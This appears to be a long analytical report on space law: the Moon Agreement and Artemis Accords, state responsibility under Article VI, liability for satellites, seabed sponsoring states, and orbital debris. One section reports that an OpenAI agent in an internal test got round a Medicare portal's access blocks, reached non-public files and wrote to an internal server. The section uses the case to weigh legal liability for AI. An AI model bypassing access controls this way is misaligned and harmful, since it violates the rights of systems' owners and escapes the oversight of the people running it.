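The Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming the Moon, but its drafters did not settle whether a company could own what it dug up there. In 1964 a working group of space lawyers had proposed a ban on "national or private appropriation", but in 1966 the ban was narrowed to states. When the US Senate considered the treaty, the United States held that a company could own resources once it had removed them. Developing countries answered that a few rich states would then take all the benefit.

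An Argentine diplomat, Aldo Armando Cocca, suggested in June 1967 that space resources should belong to all humanity. A legal subcommittee of 28 states began concerted work on the idea in 1972. The United States and Britain were among its early supporters. The Soviet Union considered the principle of common heritage imprecise and saw no practical need to settle the matter.

Austria broke the deadlock in 1978. Its draft declared the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, then added that this principle "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement". "Common heritage" therefore meant only what the agreement provided, and nobody could use the phrase to import terms from the ongoing seabed talks.

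The provisions themselves left much undecided. Under Article 11, the parties undertake to set up an international regime once exploitation of the Moon's resources "is about to become feasible". That regime must share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for those that contributed to exploring the Moon. The article does not specify the shares or the voting rules.

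The General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement without a vote in December 1979, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union signed it, and Britain also backed away. It is unclear why the Soviet Union let the text through, because nobody recorded the final committee debates. The space lawyer Bin Cheng suspected a bargain linked to the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, which the superpowers signed around then. In Washington, the L5 Society, which wanted people to settle in space, lobbied against the agreement while the government was also arguing over the common heritage principle for the seabed.

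The Moon Agreement took effect in July 1984, when five states had ratified it. Even some of its 17 present parties joined for reasons other than support for its common heritage principle. In 1984 Australia's Hawke government had relaxed its policy on uranium mining and was losing supporters to a new Nuclear Disarmament Party. The foreign minister told his department to find every multilateral disarmament treaty that Australia had not joined. Officials found the Moon Agreement, which repeats the Outer Space Treaty's limits on military activity, and Australia acceded in 1986. Storr found that the officials gave little thought to what common heritage might require.

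### National laws and the Artemis Accords

In 2015 the US Congress instead gave American citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract in space, while disclaiming sovereignty over the places those resources come from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws.

In 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles named after NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. The signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. The Accords are not legally binding and have no scheme for sharing revenue. A senior American official told Reuters that a treaty process at the United Nations would take too long, and that working with states without space programmes would be unproductive. The Accords had 24 signatories in 2023, according to Rabitz, and 43 by June 2024, according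 to The Strategist.

Russia and China have refused to join and are planning their own lunar research station. Critics argue that only an international regime could make ownership of space resources legitimate. Since 2021 a working group of the United Nations space committee has been considering whether to create one.

Australia belongs to both the Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords. Saudi Arabia signed the Accords in 2022, and its withdrawal from the Moon Agreement took effect in January 2024. The Accords attracted more than twice as many states in four years as the Moon Agreement has in over forty, but they commit signatories to much less. A signatory can abandon the principles without breaking a treaty, and it accepts no duty to pay anyone.

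### What comparative studies have found

Young and Osherenko (1993) led the best-known attempt to test such explanations systematically, published as *Polar politics*. They drew up hypotheses about power, interests, knowledge and outside events, and asked researchers from four countries to check them against the same five cases, none of them Antarctic. The cases were Arctic air pollution and the regimes for North Pacific fur seals, the Svalbard islands, polar bears and the ozone layer.

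Levy, Young and Zurn (1995) summarised the findings of this and similar projects in *The Study of International Regimes*. They found little support for the theory that a regime needs one dominant state to create it. In virtually every success, one or more individuals had provided leadership at a turning point, by using a state's power, supplying an idea or brokering a deal. Unrelated events also mattered. The First World War interrupted talks on Svalbard for six years, and the regime that states created in 1920 was radically different from the proposals of 1914. Levy and colleagues concluded that regimes form in several ways and that searching for conditions present in every success would probably be fruitless.

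The finding about leaders is of limited use because the failures had leaders too. Baruch proposed a plan in 1946, and Pardo came up with the idea behind the seabed regime. Rabitz credits Australia with leading the parties to the Madrid Protocol, but notes that Australia had also been instrumental in negotiating the convention it later abandoned.

Rabitz uses three factors to judge whether states could now agree to treat space resources as common heritage. He asks whether one side's gain is the other's loss, whether a capable state is willing to lead, and whether negotiators can trade concessions across several subjects. He finds the prospects poor on all three. A company that mines an asteroid would lose whatever the regime redistributed. The United States does not want such a regime, and Rabitz doubts that China would stay committed to one as its own lunar programme grows. The space powers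 also want little that the other states could offer in exchange.

He compares space with Antarctica and the seabed, and concludes that a treaty would be easier to reach while commercial stakes are small. The Moon Agreement is a counterexample, since its stakes were tiny in 1979 and both superpowers still refused it. Rabitz treats both of his historical cases as successes overall, so his comparison does little to show which conditions are missing when treaties fail.

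### Eight conditions compared

The table compares the four pairs of treaties on eight possible conditions for early agreement. Each cell gives the successful treaty first and the failed one second. "Low present value" means that what states would have given up was worth little at the time, and "few necessary parties" means that only a few states could have made the treaty pointless by refusing.

| Condition | Antarctica 1959 / 1988 | Space 1967 / 1979 | Atomic energy 1957 / 1946 | Seabed 1994 / 1982 | Pairs in which the success scores higher |
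|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low present value | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Partly / No | Yes / Partly | 2 |
| Unknown winners | Partly / Partly | Yes / No | No / No | No / No | 1 |
| Few necessary parties | Yes / Partly | Yes / Yes | Partly / Yes | No / No | 1 |
| Prior scientific cooperation | Yes / Yes | Partly / Partly | Partly / No | Partly / Partly | 1 |
| Cheap checking | Yes / Partly | Partly / Partly | Partly / No | Partly / Partly | 2 |
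| Prohibited act easy to separate | Yes / No | Yes / No | No / No | No / No | 2 |
| No established industry | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Partly / No | Partly / Partly | 1 |
| Shared superpower interest | Yes / Yes | Yes / No | Yes / No | Partly / No | 3 |

Shared superpower interest best distinguishes the treaties that succeeded from those that failed. The one exception is the minerals convention. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it, but their agreement was not enough because Australia and France held a veto.

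The conditions that people most often associate with early agreement predict success less reliably. In 1988 Antarctica had no mining industry, no known deposits of value and thirty years of scientific cooperation, but the minerals convention still failed. The Moon had no industry in 1979 either, and the Moon Agreement also failed. Low stakes may have helped states to agree in 1959 and 1967, but they did not guarantee agreement. They also made it easier to walk away, since Australia lost no income by abandoning the minerals convention.

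In Antarctica and space, whether a treaty banned an act or regulated it made a clearer difference. An observer can recognise a military base or a territorial claim, and a state complies with a ban on either by refraining. The minerals convention and the Moon Agreement instead allowed an activity on conditions that somebody had to set, supervise and revise. The Madrid Protocol supports this interpretation, because the same governments accepted a ban soon after rejecting a system of permits. But a clear-cut ban is not essential, since the atomic agency succeeded even though civil and military work use the same materials.

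Easy verification seems to have helped in Antarctica, where an inspector can see most of what matters. It has been hard to reproduce elsewhere. *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* found that later arms control initiatives took broad inspiration from the Antarctic Treaty, but that regional differences limited what they could adapt.

In all four pairs, the failed treaty also went further than the successful one in settling who would control or profit from something valuable. The Baruch Plan's authority would have owned or managed dangerous atomic plants, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspected mainly what it helped to supply. The minerals convention would have allowed permits for land whose ownership the Antarctic Treaty had left open. The 1994 seabed agreement kept an international authority but removed many of its powers over companies.

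### What so few cases cannot show

Anyone who looks for such a pattern already knows which treaties failed, and with only four pairs some pattern will usually turn up. Suppose a condition has no effect at all, and in each pair is equally likely to favour the success, favour the failure or make no difference. The chance that it favours the success in at least three pairs out of four is one in nine. With eight independent conditions of this kind, the chance that at least one does so is:

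*1 − (8/9)⁸ = 61 percent*

The record of shared superpower interest could therefore be due to chance, although the diplomatic papers give separate reasons to think that interest mattered. The entries in the table are also judgments, and changing two or three would alter the ranking.

Each pair covers the same subject but different periods. Between 1946 and 1957 the Soviet Union acquired the bomb, Stalin died and civil reactors began to operate. Five of the eight conditions improved together, so this pair doesn't show which of them was decisive. The pairs also aren't independent. Storr points out that the same governments, departments and lawyers often worked on Antarctica, space and the seabed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The disputes over common heritage on the Moon and on the seabed were partly the same dispute.

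Larger samples avoid some of these problems. According to an overview by E-IR, an international relations website, much of the research on regimes consists of case studies whose results are hard to combine, but quantitative work is growing. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Barbara Koremenos examined a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. About half included provisions for settling disputes, which were more common where states were uncertain about the future or tempted to cheat. This suggests that states fit the terms of a treaty to the problem. But she drew her sample from the United Nations Treaty Series, which publishes treaties that have taken effect, so it could include the Moon Agreement but not the minerals convention, which never took effect.

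In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of whether treaties work and combined the results of the 82 strongest. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. In other fields, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve the results. This is discouraging for the Antarctic and outer space treaties, which set no penalty for a breach.

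However, studies of this kind measure a treaty's effect by comparing behaviour with and without it. There is no earlier behaviour to compare when a treaty bans an activity nobody has begun.

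## State responsibility for private companies under Article VI

Under general international law, a state is not normally responsible for what its citizens and companies do. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies this law, explains in its commentary that an act counts as the state's only if it comes from the state's own organs or from people they direct, instigate or control. A state can also become responsible by adopting private conduct as its own. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the occupation became an act of Iran once Iranian leaders endorsed it.

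A state that is not responsible for a private act may still be responsible for failing in its own duty to prevent or punish it. The Commission cites the Tellini case of 1923, which arose when assassins in Greece killed the chairman and several members of an international commission marking the Greek–Albanian border. A panel of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state bears responsibility in such a case only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent the crime and bring the criminals to justice.

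States can agree on a different rule for a particular field, and in the 1960s they did so for space.

### The compromise over private companies

In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that only states be allowed to operate in space. The United States could not accept this. The telephone company AT&T had paid for the Telstar satellite, and in August that year Congress authorised a private corporation to run international satellite communications.

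The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a compromise in the General Assembly's declaration of December 1963. Companies could operate in space, but a state had to be responsible for each of them. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty repeats these terms almost word for word. Neither government gave up much, because the Soviet Union had no private companies and the American government already controlled the rockets and launch sites that any company would need.

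### What Article VI requires

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states "shall bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. States must also make sure that these activities comply with the treaty. If a private probe contaminated Mars in breach of Article IX, its state could not escape responsibility by showing that it had never directed the company.

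Von der Dunk, in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law* (2025), describes a state's responsibility for private companies under Article VI as direct and full. He attributes this largely to an assumption that only a few governments would have the technology for space and that they would easily control any company that joined them. Other lawyers are more cautious. Samuel White, in the Lieber Institute's *Time to Treat Hackers Like Satellites* (2025), notes that the Woomera Manual, a guide to the law on military space operations, stresses how hard it is to establish a state's liability for private operators in practice.

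The treaty leaves its main terms undefined:

- **"National activities"** generally include those that a company conducts from a state's territory and those of the state's own citizens and companies, according to von der Dunk. They arguably also include activities involving spacecraft that the state has registered. If a French company controls a satellite from Texas, both France and the United States may be responsible.
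- **The "appropriate State"** is the one that must license and oversee the company. The phrase is singular, but the treaty gives no way to choose between France and the United States in this example. Both might demand a licence, or each might leave the job to the other.
- **"Authorization and continuing supervision"** means approval before the activity starts and oversight for as long as it lasts. A launch permit alone is not enough for a satellite that will operate for fifteen years. But the treaty does not say how strict the conditions must be or how often a government must check them.

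### Liability and registration

Article VII makes a "launching State" liable to compensate other parties for damage that a space object causes. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, this term covers any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. One satellite may therefore have several launching states, and the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

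A launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim's government has to prove the damage and identify a launching state, but it does not have to show that anyone was careless. According to Von der Dunk, the rule was adopted because victims might lack the technology to find out what went wrong and because governments regarded space activities as unusually hazardous. For damage in orbit, where both parties operate spacecraft, the victim must prove fault. The convention does not define fault, and there is no agreed technical standard for how careful an operator must be.

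In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million, mostly for finding and removing the debris. Although the applicable standard was absolute liability and there was no doubt whose satellite it was, the Soviet Union paid only C$3 million, in 1981, and did not accept liability.

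The Registration Convention of 1975 requires a launching state to record each object it launches. If an object has several launching states, they choose one to register it. The state of registry keeps jurisdiction and control over the object under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty.

### One satellite and three countries

The rules become harder to apply when a satellite changes owners. In August 1989, an American rocket carried the television satellite Marcopolo 1 into orbit from Florida for its owner, British Satellite Broadcasting, which sold it to a Swedish operator in 1993.

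The United States was a launching state because the rocket took off from its territory. Britain was one too if a state "procures" a launch when one of its private companies buys it, but lawyers disagree about this. Sweden had no part in the launch and could not become a launching state by acquiring the satellite four years later.

Suppose a satellite with the same history fell from low orbit onto a Brazilian town and caused $30 million of damage. If Britain counts as a launching state, Brazil could claim the whole sum from either Britain or the United States, and whichever paid could ask the other to contribute. Sweden would owe nothing under the Liability Convention, although a Swedish company controlled the satellite.

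If the Swedish operator instead steered the satellite into a Japanese one, Japan would have to prove fault by a launching state or by "persons for whom it is responsible". Britain and the United States could argue that they were not responsible for a Swedish company. If they succeeded, Japan would have to rely on Sweden's general responsibility under Article VI and could not use the convention's procedure for claims.

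Registration causes a similar mismatch. Only a launching state can register an object, so Sweden could supervise the company while formal jurisdiction over the satellite remained with Britain or the United States. Governments can deal with these mismatches by agreement. For instance, the seller's government can ask the buyer's government to cover any future claims before it approves a sale. The victim can still pursue the original launching states, so the agreement only determines which government ultimately pays.

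### How governments supervise space companies

Norway passed the first national space law in 1969. Von der Dunk finds that more countries are adopting such laws as private companies grow. All of these laws require some form of authorisation, with conditions on the safe use of technology. Almost all also deal with liability, because governments want to recover from the operator any money they have to pay on foreign claims. The United States requires launch companies to insure against third-party claims, up to $500 million.

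Governments also have a practical hold over satellite companies, which need radio frequencies to control their spacecraft. A company cannot obtain internationally protected frequencies directly from the International Telecommunication Union. Its government has to request them and then assign them to the company. This helps explain why the best-known American penalties came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a radio regulator.

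In December 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused to let Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, operate four satellites. Each was about the size of a paperback book, and the FCC doubted that tracking systems could follow them reliably. Swarm launched them from India the next month anyway. In December 2018 the company agreed to pay $900,000 and submit to closer checks. The United States had done what Article VI requires by reviewing the satellites and refusing permission, but it learned only after the launch that Swarm had ignored the refusal.

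The FCC's case against the television company Dish concerned supervision at the end of a satellite's life. Dish had promised to move its EchoStar-7 satellite to a disposal orbit 300 kilometres above its operating position, but the satellite ran short of fuel and got only about 122 kilometres above that position. In October 2023 Dish accepted a penalty of $150,000, the first the FCC had imposed over space debris. The sum was small for a company with yearly revenue of more than $15 billion, but the case also showed other operators that they could be penalised.

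American supervision has gaps as well. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration licenses satellites that photograph the Earth, and the FCC licenses radio use. None has clear authority over a company that wants to repair satellites in orbit or mine the Moon. In 2016 officials used the payload review in the launch process to approve a private Moon landing by Moon Express, but the company never flew. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorise missions that Article VI covers but existing rules do not clearly govern.

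The lack of a common standard also gives companies a reason to look for a lenient state, much as shipowners register vessels under flags of convenience. Absolute liability discourages governments from offering lenient terms, since they could owe large damages, but it is a weaker deterrent for a government that wants the fees and thinks an accident unlikely. Even a conscientious regulator may struggle to judge what it is licensing. Von der Dunk doubts that governments will still have enough expertise, now that a few large companies can hire most of the best engineers.

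### The seabed's sponsoring states

The law of the sea convention gives a sponsoring state a milder duty. Nauru, a Pacific island state of roughly 10,000 people, had sponsored a mining company but feared it could not pay for a serious accident. Its concern led the Council of the International Seabed Authority to ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) for legal advice.

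In ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the eleven judges unanimously held that a sponsoring state must use adequate means and its best possible efforts to make its contractor comply, but does not guarantee that the contractor will. This due diligence standard is stricter for riskier activities, so mining demands more than exploration, and it can also rise as scientific knowledge improves. To meet it, the state must adopt and enforce laws, because a contract with the company is not enough. The state also has direct duties, such as applying a precautionary approach when there are plausible signs of danger but the evidence is incomplete.

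The victim must prove that the sponsoring state failed in its duty and that this failure caused damage. According to ITLOS's press summary, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011), a sponsoring state has no residual liability for losses that its company cannot pay. If a company causes $100 million of damage but has only $20 million, and its state supervised it properly, the remaining $80 million goes unpaid. The judges suggested that states consider a trust fund to cover such losses. If a falling satellite caused the same damage, the launching state would be absolutely liable for the full $100 million.

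The judges also held developing countries to the same general standard as developed ones. They feared that companies from rich countries would otherwise set up subsidiaries in poor ones to escape strict controls, creating sponsoring states "of convenience". But the precautionary duty depends partly on a state's capabilities, so it may be stricter for Germany than for Nauru.

Due diligence is easier for states to accept because a careful government can avoid liability, but it is worse for victims, who must investigate a foreign government's regulatory record before they can recover compensation from that government.

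### An AI agent in an Australian government portal

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, often with tools such as a web browser. On 18 June 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, ran an internal test in which an agent had to find figures on Australian spending on medicines. The agent tried a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal blocked the agent from some information and that the agent got round the blocks. It reached non-public files and, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, wrote files to an internal server.

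OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The delay in reporting the breach caused as much anger as the breach. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened (Stone, 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*). The company told Australia 30 days after that, in an email to a public mailbox. Australia had not detected the breach on its own, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

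Only the ordinary rule applies to this breach today, because no treaty extends the space or seabed rules to AI. The table shows what the United States might owe Australia if states adopted similar rules for AI companies.

| Rule | What Australia would have to show | What the United States would probably owe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state responsibility | American direction or adoption of the act, or failure in an American duty | Nothing, on the known facts |
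| Article VI | An American national activity that broke an international rule, or a lack of authorisation and supervision | Reparation for a proven breach, and a working system of licences |
| Absolute liability, as on the ground | Damage, and that the agent came from the United States | Compensation for the damage |
| Liability for fault, as in orbit | Damage due to carelessness by OpenAI or the American government | Compensation, if Australia proved the carelessness |
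| Sponsoring state | Poor American laws or supervision, and damage that resulted from them | Compensation for that damage; nothing if supervision was adequate |

Under the ordinary rule, Australia's best argument would be that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. There is no public evidence that the American government knew about the agent in June, when OpenAI itself did not know about it. Governments also disagree about how far this duty applies to computer networks.

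A rule like Article VI would make the United States responsible for OpenAI's test, but Australia would still have to identify an obligation that the United States had broken. The Outer Space Treaty lists obligations for states and their companies. AI has no equivalent list, and governments dispute whether entering another state's computers without causing damage violates its sovereignty. The duty to authorise and supervise would be easier to apply, since no US federal law requires a company to get a licence before testing an AI agent. States that copied Article VI would therefore also have to agree on what AI companies may not do.

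Under absolute liability, Australia would not have to prove carelessness, but there may be little to compensate. The Liability Convention covers death, injury and damage to property, and copying aggregate statistics is hard to describe as any of these. Australia's main loss was probably the cost of investigating the breach and checking its systems. Canada's claim over Kosmos 954 is comparable because it was largely for cleanup costs, and the Soviet Union paid part of it.

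Under the seabed rule, Australia would have to show that better American supervision would have made a difference. If the law had required companies to report any intrusion within 72 hours of discovering it, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by 14 August, 27 days earlier than 10 September. But the breach would still have happened. To hold the United States liable for the intrusion itself, Australia would need to identify a missing safeguard that would have stopped the agent, such as a requirement to run these tests without access to the live internet.

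### Whether to borrow Article VI for AI

White has proposed a version of this rule for cyber operations. Governments often tolerate criminal or patriotic hackers on their territory and then deny any connection with them. If states answered for harmful operations from their territory, as they do for space activities, the victim would not have to prove that a government had directed the hackers, and governments would have a reason to watch them. White concedes that causation and fault would still be hard to prove. The comparison with space is also imperfect, because a hacker tries to hide from the state, whereas a satellite company has to apply to it for frequencies and a launch licence.

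AI developers resemble satellite companies more closely than hackers do. The largest are registered businesses with known offices, and a government can inspect or fine them. A rule like Article VI would also avoid a problem in criminal law. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, notes that an agent cannot legally hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company itself had that intent or knowledge, which is very difficult if the agent did something nobody had foreseen. A state's duty to supervise a company does not depend on what the agent intended.

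Von der Dunk is less confident that space law can cope with AI, because he thinks terms such as "national activities" may no longer be adequate if machines rather than people make the decisions. This worry seems exaggerated for the Medicare breach. OpenAI chose to run the test and gave the agent its task and internet access, so a regulator could treat the test as the company's activity whatever the agent did next. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, similarly says in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it".

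Deciding which state should be responsible is harder. In the Medicare case, one American company built and ran the agent. But a Brazilian firm might use an American model in an Irish data centre and damage a hospital in Kenya. The United States could control the model's design, Ireland the data centre and Brazil the firm that gave the instructions. When a satellite is transferred between countries, states can at least refer to its launch and a register under space law. States could create a register for AI models, but they would still have to choose whether the developer's state or the user's should pay.

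Open weights are a greater difficulty. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can download the model, alter it and run it. The developer's state could require a licence before publication, but neither the state nor the company could supervise the copies afterwards. A satellite sold in orbit has one operator at a time, whereas a published model may have thousands, many of them unknown. Responsibility could pass to the states where people run the copies, but those states may have had no say in the model's release. States could instead treat publication like a hazardous launch and make the developer's state liable for whatever followed. That would give governments a strong incentive to prohibit open weights, even for models that do little harm.

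The most serious obstacle may be proving who was responsible. Radar can track a satellite, and Canada had pieces of Kosmos 954 as evidence. An intrusion by an AI agent may leave only server logs, which may not be enough to identify the model or who was running it. Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI reviewed its own records and reported it. If a report could expose the American government to an automatic claim for compensation, both the company and the government would have more reason to conceal a breach. Liability would therefore have to come with a duty to report, and with a penalty for concealment large enough to make hiding a breach worse than admitting it.

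## How the Outer Space Treaty has coped with debris, large constellations and weapon tests

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for the satellites their companies operate, but no article limits the number of satellites or how close together they can fly. When the treaty took effect in 1967, only a few countries could launch satellites, and little more than a thousand objects in orbit were large enough to track.

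### What is in orbit

The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) put the number of working satellites at about 15,800 on 2 November 2026. Tracking networks were following about 47,360 objects, so roughly two thirds were dead satellites, used rocket stages and fragments. ESA's *Space Environment Statistics* (2025) listed about 11,600 working satellites and 41,670 tracked objects in May 2025.

| Date | Tracked objects | Main additions since the previous date |
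|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Over 1,000 | Early launches and exploding rocket stages |
| 1980 | About 5,000 | More launches and explosions |
| 2000 | About 9,000 | The same |
| 2010 | About 15,000 | A Chinese weapon test in 2007 and a collision in 2009 |
| 2020 | About 20,000 | Small satellites and the first large constellations |
| May 2025 | 41,670 | Starlink satellites, and objects found by more sensors |
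| November 2026 | 47,360 | More constellations |

The figures up to 2020 are round numbers based on the American military catalogue, whereas ESA also uses other sources. ESA (2026) listed 11,087 of the 44,964 objects in orbit at the end of 2025 as unidentified, and explained that analysts usually cannot trace the origin of objects found by better sensors. Part of the jump after 2020 therefore reflects better tracking rather than new debris.

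Most fragments are too small to track. Using a statistical model, ESA estimates that in February 2026 there were 68,450 objects larger than 10 centimetres, 1.5 million between 1 and 10 centimetres, and 230 million between 1 millimetre and 1 centimetre.

Even small fragments are dangerous because of their speed. Objects in low orbit typically collide at about 10 kilometres per second. At that speed, the energy of a 1-kilogram fragment is:

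*½ × 1 kg × (10,000 m/s)² = 50 million joules*

This is about the energy released by 12 kilograms of TNT. An aluminium ball 1 centimetre across weighs 1.4 grams, but at the same speed it has as much energy as a 1.4-tonne car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour. Satellite operators usually cannot steer around an object this small because they do not know where it is.

### Why crowding grows faster than numbers

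A collision takes two objects, so the risk depends on the number of possible pairs. A hundred satellites make 4,950 pairs and a thousand make 499,500, about a hundred times as many.

Engineers can make a rough estimate of the collision rate by treating the objects like gas molecules moving randomly in a box:

*collisions a year = ½ × objects² × target area × speed × seconds in a year ÷ volume*

The region between 800 and 900 kilometres above the Earth has a volume of about 66 billion cubic kilometres. Suppose it contains 1,000 dead objects, with a target area of 10 square metres for each pair and a speed of 10 kilometres per second. The formula gives 0.024 collisions a year, or about one every 40 years. With 10,000 objects, it gives 2.4 a year. Working satellites face a lower risk from one another because operators space them apart and can move them.

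Each collision also creates fragments that can cause more collisions. Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA warned in 1978 that this could become a chain reaction. Air resistance limits the build-up by slowing objects until they fall and burn up. This takes weeks or months at an altitude of 250 kilometres and a few years at 500, but often more than a century at 850.

In the same example, suppose that air resistance removes 2 percent of the objects each year and that every collision adds 1,000 fragments. With 500 objects, collisions add an average of six fragments a year and air resistance removes ten objects, so the total falls. With 1,000 objects, collisions add 24 and air resistance removes 20, so the total grows even if nobody launches anything. The tipping point is about 830 objects. This example exaggerates the danger by treating every fragment as large enough to destroy a satellite,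 but real cascades also depend on whether collisions add debris faster than air resistance removes it.

ESA used a more detailed model to simulate the next 200 years, running each scenario 100 times. Debris in low orbit would probably increase even if all launches stopped. If launches, explosions and disposal continue as they are now, the collision rate grows exponentially, and the overall risk reaches four times the level ESA treats as a first target for sustainability. ESA admits that any such target is subjective. It based this one on 2014 launch traffic, assuming that operators cleared 90 percent of objects from low orbit within 25 years. The results use data from January 2025, and ESA plans to update them. The model may be optimistic in assuming that constellation satellites with engines can avoid collisions for as long as they work.

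Nobody knows exactly how many satellites would be too many. *What floats around comes around*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, cites a 2023 study that found about 72,000 satellites could orbit before a cascade of collisions might begin. But a satellite at 500 kilometres adds far less long-term risk than one at 850 kilometres, so no single number can serve as a safe limit. Governments therefore face much the same problem as the players in the laboratory experiments who did not know the threshold and contributed too little.

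### Four weapon tests

Since 2007, four countries have each used a missile to destroy one of their own satellites. The fragment counts are approximate and include only pieces large enough to track.

| Date | Country | Satellite | Altitude | Tracked fragments | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | China | Fengyun-1C, 958 kg | About 850 km | 3,500 | Most are still in orbit |
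| February 2008 | United States | USA-193, about 2,300 kg | About 250 km | 170 | All had fallen by the end of 2009 |
| March 2019 | India | Microsat-R, 740 kg | About 280 km | 130 | All had fallen by 2022 |
| November 2021 | Russia | Kosmos 1408, 2,180 kg | About 480 km | 1,800 | Most fell within a few years |

The altitude of a test mattered more than the size of the satellite. Kosmos 1408 weighed more than twice as much as Fengyun-1C, but its fragments were low enough to start falling quickly. ESA attributes a 2022 spike in re-entering debris to the Russian test. Even so, astronauts on the International Space Station had to shelter in their capsules after the test. The United States said it shot down USA-193, a failed spy satellite, because its toxic fuel might have harmed people on the ground.

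Weapon tests are a small part of the debris problem. ESA has recorded 661 break-ups since 1957 and classes about 9 percent of them as deliberate, including satellites that the Soviet Union blew up after use. In the last ten years, about 2 percent of break-ups were deliberate, while propulsion faults, such as explosions of leftover fuel, caused 43 percent. The accidental collision between the American satellite Iridium 33 and the dead Russian satellite Kosmos 2251 in February 2009 left about 2,300 tracked fragments.

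Article IV does not cover any of the four tests, because the missiles carried no weapon of mass destruction and never entered orbit. The treaty also does not forbid a state from destroying its own satellite. If a fragment later hit a foreign satellite, the victim could claim compensation, but it would have to identify the fragment and prove fault.

### Why states have hardly used Article IX

Article IX applies more directly to these tests because it requires states to consult before an activity that might cause harmful interference. China, India and Russia did not consult before their tests. The United States announced its plan a week in advance but said it did not think Article IX required it to consult. A state can avoid the duty by predicting that the harm will be small.

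Other states can also request consultations under Article IX, but they have rarely invoked it, even after a dangerous incident. In 2021 China moved its space station twice to avoid satellites from Starlink, the American company SpaceX's internet constellation. China complained to the UN Secretary-General that December, but it cited Article V, which requires states to report dangers to astronauts. The United States replied that the risk of collision had been too low to require a warning.

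In *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, Ormsbee (2025) argues that Article IX no longer suits the way operators control satellites. Starlink satellites made tens of thousands of automated manoeuvres to avoid collisions in the first half of 2024, which left no time for diplomats to discuss each one. A satellite that avoids one object may move into the path of another. In 2021 a Starlink satellite came close to one belonging to OneWeb, another internet constellation, which led to a dispute over how automated systems should coordinate.

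Ormsbee proposes that satellites exchange information automatically and that governments define harmful interference to include the combined effects of many manoeuvres. Such rules would help, but the speed of automated decisions explains only part of the failure. Governments plan weapon tests and large constellations months or years in advance, so they have time to consult if they want to.

### Constellations and orbital data centres

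Starlink had about 9,400 working satellites at the start of 2026, more than half the world's total. China is building two networks, Guowang and Qianfan, and plans more than 10,000 satellites for each. By the start of 2026 it had launched fewer than 300 for the two combined. In August 2024 the upper stage of the rocket that carried the first Qianfan satellites broke up at an altitude of about 800 kilometres, where debris stays in orbit for a long time.

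SpaceX reported about 50,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2024 and about 144,000, or nearly 800 a day, in the six months to May 2025. Part of the increase reflects greater caution by SpaceX rather than greater danger. Its satellites now move when the estimated chance of a collision is only about three in ten million, while many operators wait until it is one in 10,000. The constellation also flies fairly low, so a satellite that fails should fall out of orbit within years.

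On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC, the American radio regulator, for permission to launch up to one million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres. The satellites would be solar-powered data centres running AI systems. A million satellites would be about 63 times as many as are working now and would form about 4,000 times as many pairs of satellites. If each lasted five years, SpaceX would have to retire 200,000 a year, and a failure rate of 1 percent would leave 2,000 dead satellites in orbit each year. Those at the higher altitudes would stay there for centuries. Companies often apply for many more satellites than they build, so the application is weak evidence of what SpaceX will launch.

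### How radio filings fill part of the gap

To request radio frequencies for a satellite network, a government files the planned frequencies and orbits with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Networks filed later must generally avoid interfering with earlier ones, which gives governments a reason to file early and ask for a lot. In December 2025 China filed plans for about 200,000 satellites.

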